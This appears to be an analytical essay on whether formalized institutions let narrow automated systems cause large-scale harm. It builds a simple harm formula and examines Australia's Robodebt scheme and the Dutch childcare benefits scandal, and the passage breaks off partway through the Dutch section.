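# Does institutional formalization lower the capability threshold for large-scale AI harm?

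## The question and a simple model of harm

Institutional formalization means turning an institution's work into explicit categories, records and rules, so that a decision follows from the data entered. A tax office that computes a bill from the figures on a return has formalized its work almost completely, while a village meeting that settles a boundary dispute by discussion has formalized very little. Courts, benefit offices and markets now do much of their work the way the tax office does, and such institutions can act on a machine's output as readily as on an official's judgment.

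Institutional formalization may let a weak system cause damage that would otherwise take a far more capable one. A weak system here means an automated system with one narrow function and no general reasoning, such as a formula in a benefits database, a model that scores loan applicants, or a program that executes share orders. This possibility casts doubt on the usual reasoning about dangerous AI, which is that more capable systems might cause more damage, so the heaviest precautions can wait for the most capable ones.

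The word "threshold" has two meanings in this debate that are easy to confuse. The minimum capability for harm is the least ability with which a system can cause harm of a given size in a given setting. A capability-based risk threshold is a rule, set by a developer or by law, that requires extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, or of training compute used as a stand-in for ability. Whoever writes such a rule assumes that systems below that level cannot do much damage. This assumption can fail because the minimum capability for harm depends on the setting. If the same program does trivial harm in one office and ruinous harm in another, a rule based only on the program's ability will not account for the difference.

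Most of the evidence comes from four episodes: Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued welfare debts by computer; the Dutch childcare benefits scandal; the 2010 flash crash on the US stock market; and the 2012 trading loss at the broker Knight Capital. Comparing them requires some idea of how institutions came to act on software output, and a way to judge how much of the damage came from the software.

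### From clerks to software

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002), an influential account of the change in public offices, distinguishes three forms of organization. In a street-level bureaucracy, a term taken from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, officials deal with citizens directly and have real latitude in deciding their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials enter data into fixed templates on a computer, and the program makes or proposes most of the decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, employees build the systems, oversee production and answer questions at a help desk, and they handle individual cases only if a citizen complains.

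One of their two examples was Dutch student grants. In the early days, officials of the State Student Grants Department knew most of the students they paid. They telephoned to ask how a student was getting on and estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. Their judgments were not always fair. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and when the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

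Computers came into use in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s, officials only accepted or rejected the computer's proposed decisions. A 1986 statute then set out the assessment in such detail that staff did little except type in the forms. The computer made and printed the decision, and a person reviewed the case only if the student filed an objection. From about 1996, the agency began to do without typists too, because students could enter their own data and other agencies' databases could supply the rest.

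Nobody planned this from the start. Bovens and Zouridis explain that automating one step of a process forces the office to standardize the steps before it. To print decisions from a template, the office needs a fixed set of categories for its decisions. With those categories, it can assess most cases by a standard method. That method needs a known list of facts, so the office can standardize how it collects them too. Each round leaves less for an official to judge and makes the next round of automation easier.

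Speeding fines, their other example, changed in the same way, but all at once. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let the driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. That year, the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and built an information system around a new collection agency. Cameras photographed the number plate, and the agency's computers issued the fine without human intervention. The fine for a given excess of speed was the same whatever the circumstances. Drivers who could show that a road sign had been missing lost their chance of a reduction. A speed camera has very little general ability, yet its output led to legally binding fines.

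That makes the fine a binding output, meaning it takes legal, financial or physical effect unless someone intervenes. Most computer output is not binding. A forecast, a draft or a search result has no such effect until a person acts on it.

Discretion in these offices moved to the people who wrote the software, who had to choose definitions for vague legal terms and decide which databases to connect. The designers of the student finance system, for instance, programmed in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A clerk who misreads a rule gets that clerk's own cases wrong, but a designer's misreading produces a shared error, which is a mistake in a common rule or model that recurs in every case of the same kind.

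*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in 2014 computers made 77% of decisions on Dutch child benefit, a scheme with just under two million claimants. Computers also settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted in the Netherlands each year. The programs were old and simple. They put data from citizens and other agencies into formulas and calculated the result. The chapter likens them to a Norwegian housing-aid system that would not normally be called artificial intelligence. Weak systems were therefore making millions of binding decisions well before general-purpose AI arrived.

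The Dutch agencies had also begun to rely on one another's decisions. The tax office determined a citizen's official income and the figure went into a national database, where other agencies used it to decide who qualified for means-tested help. A child benefit decision triggered the preparation of a supplementary benefit at another agency. The receiving agency mostly accepted the data without checking their substance. Mistakes were hard to undo because most of the systems had trouble applying corrections retroactively. For example, when an agency withdrew a decision that the system stored as a code, staff could not delete the code and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

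Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to "decision-making factories", large central agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under if-then rules. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. The Netherlands' detailed administrative law also made it easy for such systems to grow there. The evidence therefore shows what can happen in heavily formalized offices, but little about how much of a society's business such offices handle.

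### The lawyer in the savannah

The best-known argument that formal institutions give power to limited machines comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. His *Financial Times* essay *Beware the AI bureaucrats* (2024) argues that power depends on the environment and does not always require broad ability. In the bureaucracies people have built, someone who is good at one small thing can move taxes, payments and even soldiers. Harari therefore thought films about robot uprisings had taught people to fear the wrong thing, since the AI of the day was good only at narrow tasks and could not build a robot army or seize a country.

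Harari gives the example of a corporate lawyer in the savannah, whose legal training is worthless against an elephant or a lion. If a bureaucratic system is built and imposed on the savannah, the lawyer becomes "far more powerful than all the world's lions ...", because the lions' survival now depends on documents that lawyers draft and move about. Gardels reports in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator* that Harari told the same story in an interview with the magazine *Noema*. Harari added there that an AI doesn't need to build anything from scratch, because people insert it into systems that already work, and this is the point that matters most for weak systems.

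A second example in the essay, which gets less attention, explains the mechanism better. Before writing, owning a field meant that the neighbours agreed it was yours. In ancient Mesopotamia, it came to mean that a clay tablet recorded you as the owner. Someone with the right tablet could enforce a claim to the field in court even if the neighbours had picked fruit there for years and had never heard of that claim. Once ownership depends on the record, anyone who can change the record can change who owns the field, and changing a record takes very little strength or intelligence.

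Harari's one example of machines that have already gained power in this way is social media recommendation algorithms, which he calls primitive AIs. Companies gave them the narrow task of increasing the time users spend on the platform, and trial and error on millions of people showed that greed, hate and fear do this. He holds the algorithms largely responsible for an epidemic of conspiracy theories and social disturbance, but he gives no evidence in the essay for such a strong causal claim. The example also fits his thesis only loosely, because a recommended post is not binding in the way a tax assessment is, and a person still has to read it, believe it and act on it.

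A deeper difficulty is that the lawyer's skill, though narrow, is considerable and took years to acquire. The example shows that a specialist can be powerful in the right surroundings, but not that a poor specialist can. Harari's later versions put even more emphasis on skill. The description of his 2026 Tanner Lecture in Oxford that accompanies Video Highlight's summary, *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, calls AIs "native bureaucrats" that remember laws, transactions and scriptures far better than any human, which is a claim about very high ability in paperwork. In court, the lawyer also faces another lawyer, a judge and perhaps an appeal, none of which the lions had.

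Mark Neely, a governance adviser in Sydney, discusses the latest version of the argument in Neely (2026), *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*. He heard it in a Milan talk that gave the example of a banker who cannot use an axe but clears a forest by moving documents through the financial system. Neely finds the forecasts more elegant than well supported, which seems right. He also identifies a narrower claim that doesn't depend on them, which is that once an organization connects a system's outputs to decisions, money and permissions, the system holds institutional power, whatever anyone calls it. A permission here is an action that an institution allows an automated system to take in its name.

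Conversely, a capable model can have little effect when no institution reliably acts on its output. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe a field evaluation of a government model for detecting tax fraud. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the tax department had no settled procedure for acting on the model's warnings, so it followed up late and inconsistently. As a result, the model had less effect than a speed camera, even though it was more capable.

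So Harari's core claim still holds that how much a system can do depends heavily on what surrounds it. But we can't tell from his argument how heavily, or which features of the surroundings matter. A little arithmetic helps with both questions.

### Harm as a product of four numbers

Suppose an institution carries out N decisions in a year. A share e of them is wrong. Each error that nobody corrects costs someone s on average, and people find and undo a share r of the errors before they cause lasting loss. The year's harm is then

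H = N × e × s × (1 − r)

N counts only binding outputs, so it would not include the tax department's neglected fraud warnings. The last quantity, r, is the correction rate. It covers every means of catching a mistake in time, such as a colleague's review, a successful appeal, or a supervisor's decision to halt the program.

The figures in the following table are invented to show how the formula behaves. An office of clerks decides 20,000 cases. A program decides a million and makes four times as many mistakes per case, and people catch 30% of its errors, compared with 80% of the clerks' errors. The last column assumes the program is as accurate as the clerks.

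| Invented figures | Clerks | Software | Software as accurate as the clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions carried out (N) | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Loss per uncorrected error (s) | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Share of errors left standing (1 − r) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Harm (H) | $0.4 million | $280 million | $70 million |

The clerks make 1,000 mistakes, of which 200 go uncorrected, while the program makes 200,000, of which 140,000 go uncorrected. The program therefore does 700 times as much harm, the product of a factor of 50 from higher volume, 4 from a higher error rate and 3.5 from lost correction. Poor judgment is a minor part of the difference, since the program would still do 175 times as much harm if its error rate were the same as the clerks'. To match the clerks' $0.4 million in harm through accuracy alone, the program could make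 only about one mistake in 3,500 decisions, compared with the clerks' one in 20.

The factor of 50 should count against the program only if the institution would not have made the extra decisions without it, which has to be checked in each real case. Sometimes the caseload is the same either way. The number of Dutch families with children, for example, does not depend on how the benefit office processes their claims. If a country has a million such cases to decide, the alternative to the program is 50 offices of clerks, which together would do $20 million of harm. Compared with that, the inaccurate program is 14 times as harmful and the accurate one only 3.5 times. In other settings automation creates the cases, as when a camera records every car that passes, while patrol officers could stop only a limited number of speeding drivers.

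The invented error rate also biases the example against software. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors arose where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. A program that applies the law without fatigue or prejudice may well err less often than a clerk who looks out of the window to see who came by car. For a well-specified rule, the table's last column is probably more accurate than the middle one, and may still be too harsh on software.

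On correction, however, the Dutch evidence suggests that a system-level office does worse than clerks. The clerks' high correction rate depends on colleagues who routinely see their cases and superiors who have to sign them. A system-level office has removed most of these people and relies on citizens to object. In the child benefit system that Zouridis and colleagues describe, the amount changed automatically as a child reached certain ages, and parents did not receive the underlying decision unless they asked for it. People seldom contest a decision they have not seen. When parents did notice a wrong entry, the procedure for changing it did not always work well. This evidence doesn't give a figure for r, and 30% is a guess, but it seems clear enough that correction is less likely than with clerks, at least for errors too small to be worth contesting.

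Speed can reduce correction further. In tightly coupled systems, which react to one another too quickly for people to step in, r over the period that matters is close to zero whatever safeguards exist on paper. Dependence has a similar effect over a longer time. Harari told Gardels that a company can switch off one faulty model, but that nobody can shut down all the world's hospitals, schools and armies after finding a mistake in the systems that run them. In a companion interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he argues that a dictatorship that gathers all its information in one AI will eventually make a terrible mistake, because AI is fallible, and will have no mechanism to correct it. In terms of the formula, he is more worried about r than about e.

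The formula gives only the average harm, so shared errors need separate treatment. If the accurate program's 5% error rate comes from random mistakes, it gets about 50,000 of the million cases wrong, and that number rarely varies by more than a few hundred from year to year. If the program instead relies on a single reading of the law that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong reading spoils every case, the average harm is still $70 million. But there is no harm in 19 years out of 20, and $1.4 billion of harm in the other. Most managers would see 19 years without harm as proof that the system works. Once someone finds a shared error, though, a single repair can stop it everywhere.

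The model still makes two simplifications. It leaves out how the four quantities influence one another. For example, r tends to rise with s because people fight harder over large losses than small ones. It also uses a single s, as if each error did its damage once, although a wrong income figure in a national database can cost the same person both a housing allowance and a tax refund. One can count the second loss as part of s or as another wrong decision under N, but not both.

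### Harm by error and harm by competence

In this formula, the system's ability directly affects only the error rate. The institution determines the other terms by deciding how many cases to hand over, who checks the outputs, and what their effects on people are allowed to be.

A system with ability a has an error rate e(a), which falls as a rises. With the software's invented figures, N × s × (1 − r) comes to $1.4 billion, so the harm is $1.4 billion × e(a). It reaches $70 million when the error rate is 5% or more. Because more able systems make fewer errors, this condition puts an upper limit on ability but no lower one. If the decisions are yes or no, a program that tosses a coin gets half of them wrong and does $700 million of damage. It only needs to produce answers in a form that the institution will accept.

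Harm by competence occurs when a system does harm by doing something well, either because its user wants the harm or because its makers set it a bad goal. An example is a program that breaks into a bank's network and empties the accounts. If L is the loss when the plan succeeds and p(a) is the chance that a system of ability a can carry it out, the expected harm is p(a) × L. Since p(a) stays near zero until the system can manage every step of the plan, there is little expected harm until ability reaches some level, after which the harm may be large. That level is a minimum capability in the usual sense, so a capability-based risk threshold makes sense for this kind of danger.

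The banker who clears a forest by paperwork and the lawyer among the lions are both examples of harm by competence. Harm of that kind requires some minimum capability, and formalization may lower it. Where a forged tablet is accepted as proof of ownership, someone who wants a field that belongs to others no longer needs to drive them off it, and forging a tablet takes less capability than raising an armed band. How much less depends on how secure the archive's records are.

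Harm by error requires no minimum capability, so formalization cannot lower the threshold for it. Formalization can still raise the damage done at any given level of incompetence, by increasing N or s or by reducing r. Strictly speaking, the common phrase that bureaucracy "lowers the threshold" for AI harm applies only to harm that requires competence. A rule that requires safeguards only for highly capable systems leaves out the less capable ones, which are more likely to cause harm by error.

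Some cases are hard to assign to either category. A program can run exactly as its designers wrote it and still decide every case wrongly because the rule they wrote misstates the law. That counts as error here, because a decision is correct only if it is what the law and the facts required. The social media algorithms belong in the other category. On Harari's account, they did what their companies asked and did it well, and an algorithm better at holding attention would have done more damage. A program that correctly applies a harsh law is harder to classify. It makes no legal mistake and has little skill, and the people who wrote the law bear most of the responsibility for the resulting harm.

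Greater ability can also increase harm by error, because institutions tend to hand work to systems that look good enough and give more of it to systems that look better. Suppose an improved version of the invented program cuts its error rate from 20% to 2%, and the agency responds by raising its caseload from one million to 20 million. If the loss per error and the correction rate stay the same, total harm doubles from $280 million to $560 million.

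## How Robodebt applied one wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services operated it through Centrelink, its benefits program, while a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the benefit rules. The software had very limited capabilities. It matched records, divided annual incomes into fortnightly amounts, and produced letters and debts.

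Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight. Recipients report their earnings each fortnight, and above a set amount the payment falls as earnings rise, until it reaches zero. Someone who works from July to December and claims benefits from January to June can therefore properly receive the full payment, even though both periods fall in the same tax year. The tax office's records are much less detailed, because employers report what they paid each worker over the year and do not have to say when they paid it.

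### From a tax record to a debt

The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate committee's 2017 report, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) both describe how the scheme turned a tax record into a debt:

1. The department sent the tax office the identities of benefit recipients, and the tax office returned the income that employers had reported for them, in some cases from as far back as 2010.
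2. The program compared this figure with the income each person had reported to Centrelink and flagged any discrepancy.
3. The department wrote to the person, asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure on a website.
4. If the person did not reply, or accepted the figure without breaking it down by fortnight, the program spread the income evenly over the period of employment in the tax record. About half of the records covered a full year, or 26 fortnights.
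5. The program recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that average in every fortnight. Wherever the new amount was lower than the payment the person had received, the difference became a debt.
6. The department issued a debt notice and started collecting. It could withhold up to 15% of a continuing benefit, take a tax refund, draw on wages or bank accounts, hire private debt collectors, and even stop a debtor from leaving the country.

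The debt was thus a binding output, and some recipients did not know that it existed.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her employer's record covers the full year, so the program divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. It wrongly finds an overpayment in each of those 13. Take an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. With an income of A$1,000 she would have qualified for only A$50, so the program claims back A$450 for each fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. If her employer had supplied the right dates, the program would have averaged her pay over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt.

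Averaging can also miss a real debt. Under the same invented rules, a man on benefit all year earns A$200 every second fortnight and reports none of it. He is overpaid A$50 in each of those 13 fortnights. But his average income is A$100 a fortnight, which doesn't reduce the benefit, so the program finds no debt. Averaging can give the wrong total because the first A$100 earned each fortnight doesn't reduce the benefit, and a benefit that has reached zero can't fall further. If every dollar earned reduced the benefit by the same amount, the high and low fortnights of someone on benefit all year would cancel out.

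*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on the scheme, found that averaging had helped some people and overstated the debts of others. The department could not say how many people were in each group because it had never modelled this.

An average is reliable only when earnings are steady, and steady earnings were very rare. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed benefit records from 2010 to 2019 for a later public inquiry, and Austaxpolicy published a summary. Among recipients who had any earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods in which they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than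 their average.

A more capable program would have done no better with the same data, because many different patterns of fortnightly pay add up to A$26,000 and the annual total doesn't show which one is correct. Only payslips, bank statements or the employer's payroll records could have reduced the errors, and someone had to collect them.

### Who had to check

Until 2015, that person was usually an official. The department had matched its records against tax data since 2004, and Glenn reports that this turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff had time to investigate only about 20,000 of them, and chose those most likely to involve a real overpayment. An officer contacted the recipient and could get records from the employer if the recipient had none. In 2009–10, these checks cleared 25.5% of the discrepancies because the recipient had been paid correctly.

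In July 2015 the department began an interim process in which officers worked through 100,000 discrepancies by hand, doing what the software would later do. The automated system started with 1,000 cases in July 2016 and went into full operation that September. From November 2016, according to the Parliament of Australia, the department no longer required an officer to verify a person's income. It was soon starting between 10,000 and 20,000 interventions a week, compared with 20,000 a year under the old process. It planned 783,000 for the financial year 2016–17, about 39 times the old annual number. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) points out that the calculation itself had not changed, but the information that went into it had.

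The new process also reversed the burden of proof. Normally, whoever claims a debt has to show that it exists. Under Robodebt, the department needed only a discrepancy, and the recipient had to disprove the debt. The department kept its legal power to demand payroll records from employers but stopped using it, while recipients had no such power. The tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep their records for two years, yet the department asked about jobs held up to six years earlier, some with employers that had since closed.

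The letters made the task harder. Until January 2017 they left out the compliance helpline number and did not explain averaging. They asked people to "confirm" their income, and anyone who confirmed a correct annual total unknowingly agreed to have it averaged. The program added a 10% recovery fee when people did not respond, though by law the fee applied only to people who had no reasonable excuse for withholding information.

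Glenn's report describes several people who complained to the Ombudsman. In the six cases below, the department recalculated the debt after the person challenged it.

| Person | Debt first claimed | Debt after reassessment | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | A$0 | The tax record showed a full year in a job she had left in November |
| Ms C | A$4,386.09 | A$507.55 | She had several casual jobs and did not know how to correct the fortnightly figures |
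| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | A$0 | He confirmed a correct annual total for irregular shift work |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 | She found the debt notice a few days before giving birth |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 | She had her payslips but could not work out how to enter them |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 | The letters went to her parents' address while she was overseas |

The six debts fell by 92% in total, from about A$20,600 to A$1,700, though four of the six people still owed something. People with badly inflated debts were more likely to complain, so the typical error was probably smaller. Human checks did not always work, since the first officer to look at Ms H's evidence wrongly decided that she had worked the whole year. Ms C told the Ombudsman's office that she had lost her job because of the stress, and she wrote to the minister that she was having suicidal thoughts. Less than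 two weeks later, her debt fell by almost A$3,900.

People argued most at the time about the 20% of recipients who answered the first letter with an explanation and turned out to owe nothing. Journalists called this an error rate. The department objected that it had only asked a question, and Glenn agreed, adding that officers had cleared a similar share under the old process. But officers had also checked the other 80%, whereas the automated system's 80% included everyone who never replied. The old cases were also the most suspicious. Glenn acknowledges that the wider group covered by the automated system may have contained more people with no debt, and if so, an unchanged clearance rate means the system was missing more of them.

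### One rule for 400,000 cases

Averaging was a shared error, which makes the number of wrong decisions much harder to predict than separate mistakes do. Suppose there are N = 400,000 cases, close to Robodebt's eventual total, and each has a p = 5% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong cases is N × p = 20,000, whether the errors are shared or separate.

If the mistakes are independent, each case contributes p × (1 − p) to the variance of the total. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and the usual measure of spread, is

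√(N × p × (1 − p)) = √(400,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 138 cases

The total will therefore almost always be between 19,500 and 20,500. An agency can plan for that by hiring enough reviewers and setting aside money for refunds.

If one rule is either right for everybody or wrong for everybody, the number of wrong cases is 0 with a probability of 95% and 400,000 with a probability of 5%. The standard deviation is now

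N × √(p × (1 − p)) = 400,000 × 0.218 ≈ 87,000 cases

This is √N, or about 632, times as large, so the gap widens as the caseload grows. In most offices, errors are partly correlated because staff share manuals and training. If the errors in any two cases have a correlation of ρ, the variance is N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ). Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 138 to about 8,700.

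Legally, Robodebt was close to the all-or-nothing case. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement with recipients, Murphy (2021) declared a debt invalid if it was based only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. This applied to every such debt at once. The amounts were less uniform, since averaging could eliminate one person's debt and multiply another's.

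When a tribunal rejects a rule used in many cases, it shows that the rule is wrong in all of them, which should make a shared error easier to find than one clerk's slip. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, rejected income averaging many times. Each time, the government accepted the result for the person who had appealed but went on averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later recommended that the benefits agency bring tribunal cases with wider legal importance to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

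The scheme stopped only after Deanna Amato brought a test case in the Federal Court. She had worked full-time for half a tax year and claimed a student benefit for the other half, almost exactly like the woman in the example above. In September 2019, while the case was under way, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government conceded the case and announced in November that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

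### What the government claimed and what it paid back

*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's final report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Murphy gives a slightly higher total of at least A$1.763 billion, or roughly A$4,100 per person. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people.

These totals measure debts that had no proper legal basis, but people may still have owed some of the money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* has a separate category for people whose debt, once the department had recalculated it properly, was at least as large as the amount it had taken from them. The government had not established how much of the A$1.76 billion it had a valid claim to.

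The government returned most of the money fairly quickly after it conceded. By the end of March 2021 it had refunded A$723.1 million, according to ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*, and had agreed to drop another A$398 million in debts it had not yet collected. The first settlement added A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission then published thousands of internal documents, and two recipients used them to seek an appeal against the settlement, arguing that officials had known more than the court was told.

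That led to the second settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, sets out the terms. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000. They can choose a fixed payment of up to A$1,750 or an individual assessment, which can lead to a payment of up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. For the first time, people who became ill after losing someone close to them can also claim, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach writes that many such deaths have been documented.

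The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Refunds covered A$723 million of the A$751 million, or 96%, but a refund in 2020 came too late for someone who had lost a job over the debt in 2017. Services Australia's information page *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the likely start of the individually assessed payments, 13 years after the scheme began.

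### Was the software to blame?

In late 2014, before anyone had programmed averaging, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law was based on a person's actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015, a minute to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, included the department's warning that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission, in passages that Beach quotes, found that the drafters had avoided the problem by leaving out any mention of averaging and stating, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. It also found that Morrison had failed to ask why the warning had disappeared.

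In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his investigation in 2017. The commission cleared four others, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because the key admissions it obtained could not be used in a criminal trial.

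The courts' view of what officials knew has also become harsher. In 2021, Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew it was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. Beach, who had the Royal Commission's documents, wrote that continuing the scheme after the start of 2017 was "clearly disreputable" and that the case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing was stronger from then on. The parties settled, so no court has ruled on that claim.

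Human decisions caused the error in Robodebt. RMIT University's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina, who argues that the machine did not fail and that people misjudged its limits. The Australian Academy of the Humanities likewise blames a series of human decisions. Ilyushina and the Academy say less about why the error reached so many people, so their accounts don't show that the software was incidental.

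In the interim process of 2015–16, officers applied the new approach by hand, which helps to separate the effects of the rule from those of the software. They processed 100,000 discrepancies, five times the old annual number, so a bad rule could spread without full automation. But the automated system was meant to handle almost eight times that number in a single year. It also removed the conversations people had been having with officers. Glenn notes that everyone who responded during the interim process had spoken to an officer who could listen to an explanation, use some judgment and enter the right figures. Nobody has published error rates for the two periods, so we can't tell how many mistakes those conversations caught.

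Automation also created most of the cases. Under the old process, the department did not pursue about 280,000 discrepancies a year because checking them cost too much. The software made it cheap to pursue them all, and without it the promised savings would have been hard to justify. The department made a separate decision to stop asking employers for records. The software could send 20,000 letters a week to recipients, so it could presumably have sent some to employers, though the department would then have needed staff to handle the replies.

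The compliance staff who knew the work best had little chance to object. They told their union that they had not seen the system before its launch and could have pointed out many of its problems. Once it was running, no individual officer could decide to stop averaging. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission calling the system "extremely rigid", since the coded rules stayed in force until somebody changed them.

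The best chance to change the system came in early 2017, when public criticism led the department to pause it and the Ombudsman investigated. The Ombudsman's report that April criticized the letters, the website and the planning, but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. The department then resumed the system, which ran for another two and a half years. Software played no part in misleading the Ombudsman, but it made the delay more harmful by opening cases much faster. Officers had opened fewer than 400 cases a week under the old manual process, while the automated system opened between 10,000 and 20,000 a week in late 2016.

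## How Dutch benefit rules turned small mistakes into ruinous debts

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, many parents had made a mistake, such as leaving a signature off a contract or paying a contribution late, whereas Robodebt charged many people for debts they did not owe. Most of the harm to the Dutch parents came from the government's response. It demanded back as much as a whole year's benefit and often treated the mistake as fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, and how the debts led to evictions and divorces. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

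A self-learning model helped choose which parents to check, but the penalties came from rules that officials also applied to parents the model had never selected.

### All or nothing

Since 2005, the Dutch childcare benefit has covered part of a family's childcare costs through monthly advances. Parents pay the rest, and the benefits office settles the final amount later. That office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, was then part of the tax administration. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) explains that until 2011 the office's computer systems were so poor that it could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. By then most parents would have spent the money on childcare.

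Professor Zijlstra reconstructs the all-or-nothing rule from court judgments in a paper appended to the committee's report. Parents had to prove that they had childcare costs and how much they had paid. If a document was missing or incomplete, the office could recalculate the benefit, however minor the fault. A contract that lacked a signature or the hourly price did not count as a contract, so the family had no right to any benefit. Parents also lost the whole benefit if they could not show that they had paid the full costs, including their own contribution. The office then had to reclaim the entire advance, and neither the office nor a court could reduce the claim in proportion to the fault.

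A hypothetical family has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 80% of this, or €9,600, and the parents owe the other €2,400. They pay only €2,160, which is €240 less than they owe.

| Invented family | Proportionate rule | All-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that the parents can show they paid | €11,760 | €11,760 |
| Benefit they may keep | €9,408 | €0 |
| Debt | €192 | €9,600 |

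The debt under the all-or-nothing rule is 50 times as large. In general, if childcare costs C, the benefit covers a share b of that cost, and the parents cannot prove they paid a share u of it, a proportionate rule produces a debt of b × u × C. The all-or-nothing rule produces a debt of b × C, which is 1/u times as large, so the penalty is more disproportionate for smaller mistakes.

One real case was more extreme than the invented one. A parent's childcare for 2013 cost €11,891, and the parent could document only €11,775.56 in payments. The missing €115.44 was less than 1% of the cost, but the office reduced the whole year's benefit to zero. By the formula, the debt was about 103 times what a proportionate rule would have produced. A court overturned the decision in April 2019 because the difference was so small.

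The all-or-nothing rule raises s, the loss per uncorrected error in the formula for harm. It can multiply the damage by 50 or 100 even if the number of decisions, the error rate and the correction rate stay the same. This doesn't require a computer, since a clerk could set a benefit to zero by hand.

Formalization nevertheless helps explain why the rule had no exceptions. In 2004 the advisory department of the Council of State, which reviews Dutch bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let the office depart from the standard rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined. According to the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee, the cabinet argued in effect that an office paying so many benefits had to run like a machine, and that exceptions would disrupt it. Parliament considered adding a clause but passed the law without one.

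The office also defended the rule as a deterrent. If parents who overstated their costs only had to repay the excess, it argued, they would lose nothing by trying, and many would never be checked. This is a fair objection to a purely proportionate rule, but making parents repay the whole benefit is a poor remedy. Suppose the office checks one claim in ten. A parent who invents 5% of the costs gains 5% of the benefit if unchecked and loses the 95% they were entitled to if checked, so on average they lose. A parent who invents half the costs gains 50% if unchecked and loses 50% if checked, so on average they come out well ahead. Someone who invents all of the costs has no genuine benefit to lose. Leaving aside fines and prosecution, the rule therefore deterred small exaggerations but did little to deter large frauds.

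### What the courts accepted

Parents could appeal, but the courts mostly upheld the rule. The final court for these disputes was the judicial division of the Council of State, the same institution whose advisory department had asked for the hardship clause.

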